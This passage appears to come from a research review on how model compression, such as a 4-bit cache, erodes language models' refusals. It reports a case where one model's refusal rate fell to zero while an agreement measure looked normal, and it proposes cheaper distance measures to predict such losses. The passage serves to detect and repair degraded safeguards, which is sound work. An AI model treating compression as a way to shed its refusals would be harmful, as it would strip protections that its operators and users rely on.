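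If one shared step loses 40% of the refusals and separate steps lose 10%, the score is 75%, the share of the loss that separate steps avoid. This suggests that finer steps will repair most of the damage. Together with a count of the layers that affect refusal, the score identified the right kind of repair for nine models and for a tenth from a family the researchers had not used before. It needs only 20 prompts, but the refusals must be counted before the score can be calculated. It predicts which repair will work, not how many refusals a new copy will lose.

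Xu and colleagues also report a case where an agreement measure did not reveal the change in refusals. When they used Qwen-2.5-7B with a 4-bit cache to check tokens drafted by another model, its refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero, while the share of drafted tokens it accepted, 23.5%, looked ordinary. That share measures the compressed model's agreement with the drafting model rather than with its own original, so it isn't a fair test of distance.

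No study has shown that a distance measured on harmful and borderline prompts predicts changes in refusal for models and formats it was not fitted to. Kadadekar's wording score doesn't fill this gap, because it requires the compressed copy's replies and its cutoff was chosen using the same copies it was tested on.

A proper test would measure KL divergence over the opening tokens of the original's replies to such prompts. Researchers would fit its relation to refusal on some models, then predict refusal in others before testing them. KL divergence measures the size of a change but not whether it makes refusal more or less likely, so at most it could be expected to predict churn, the share of prompts where the model switches between refusing and answering in either direction. Predicting whether refusals rise or fall would take a signed measure, such as the change in the probability of opening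 with a refusal. Either measure would take less computation than generating and judging full replies, because it needs only one pass over each prompt and a few tokens of the original's reply.
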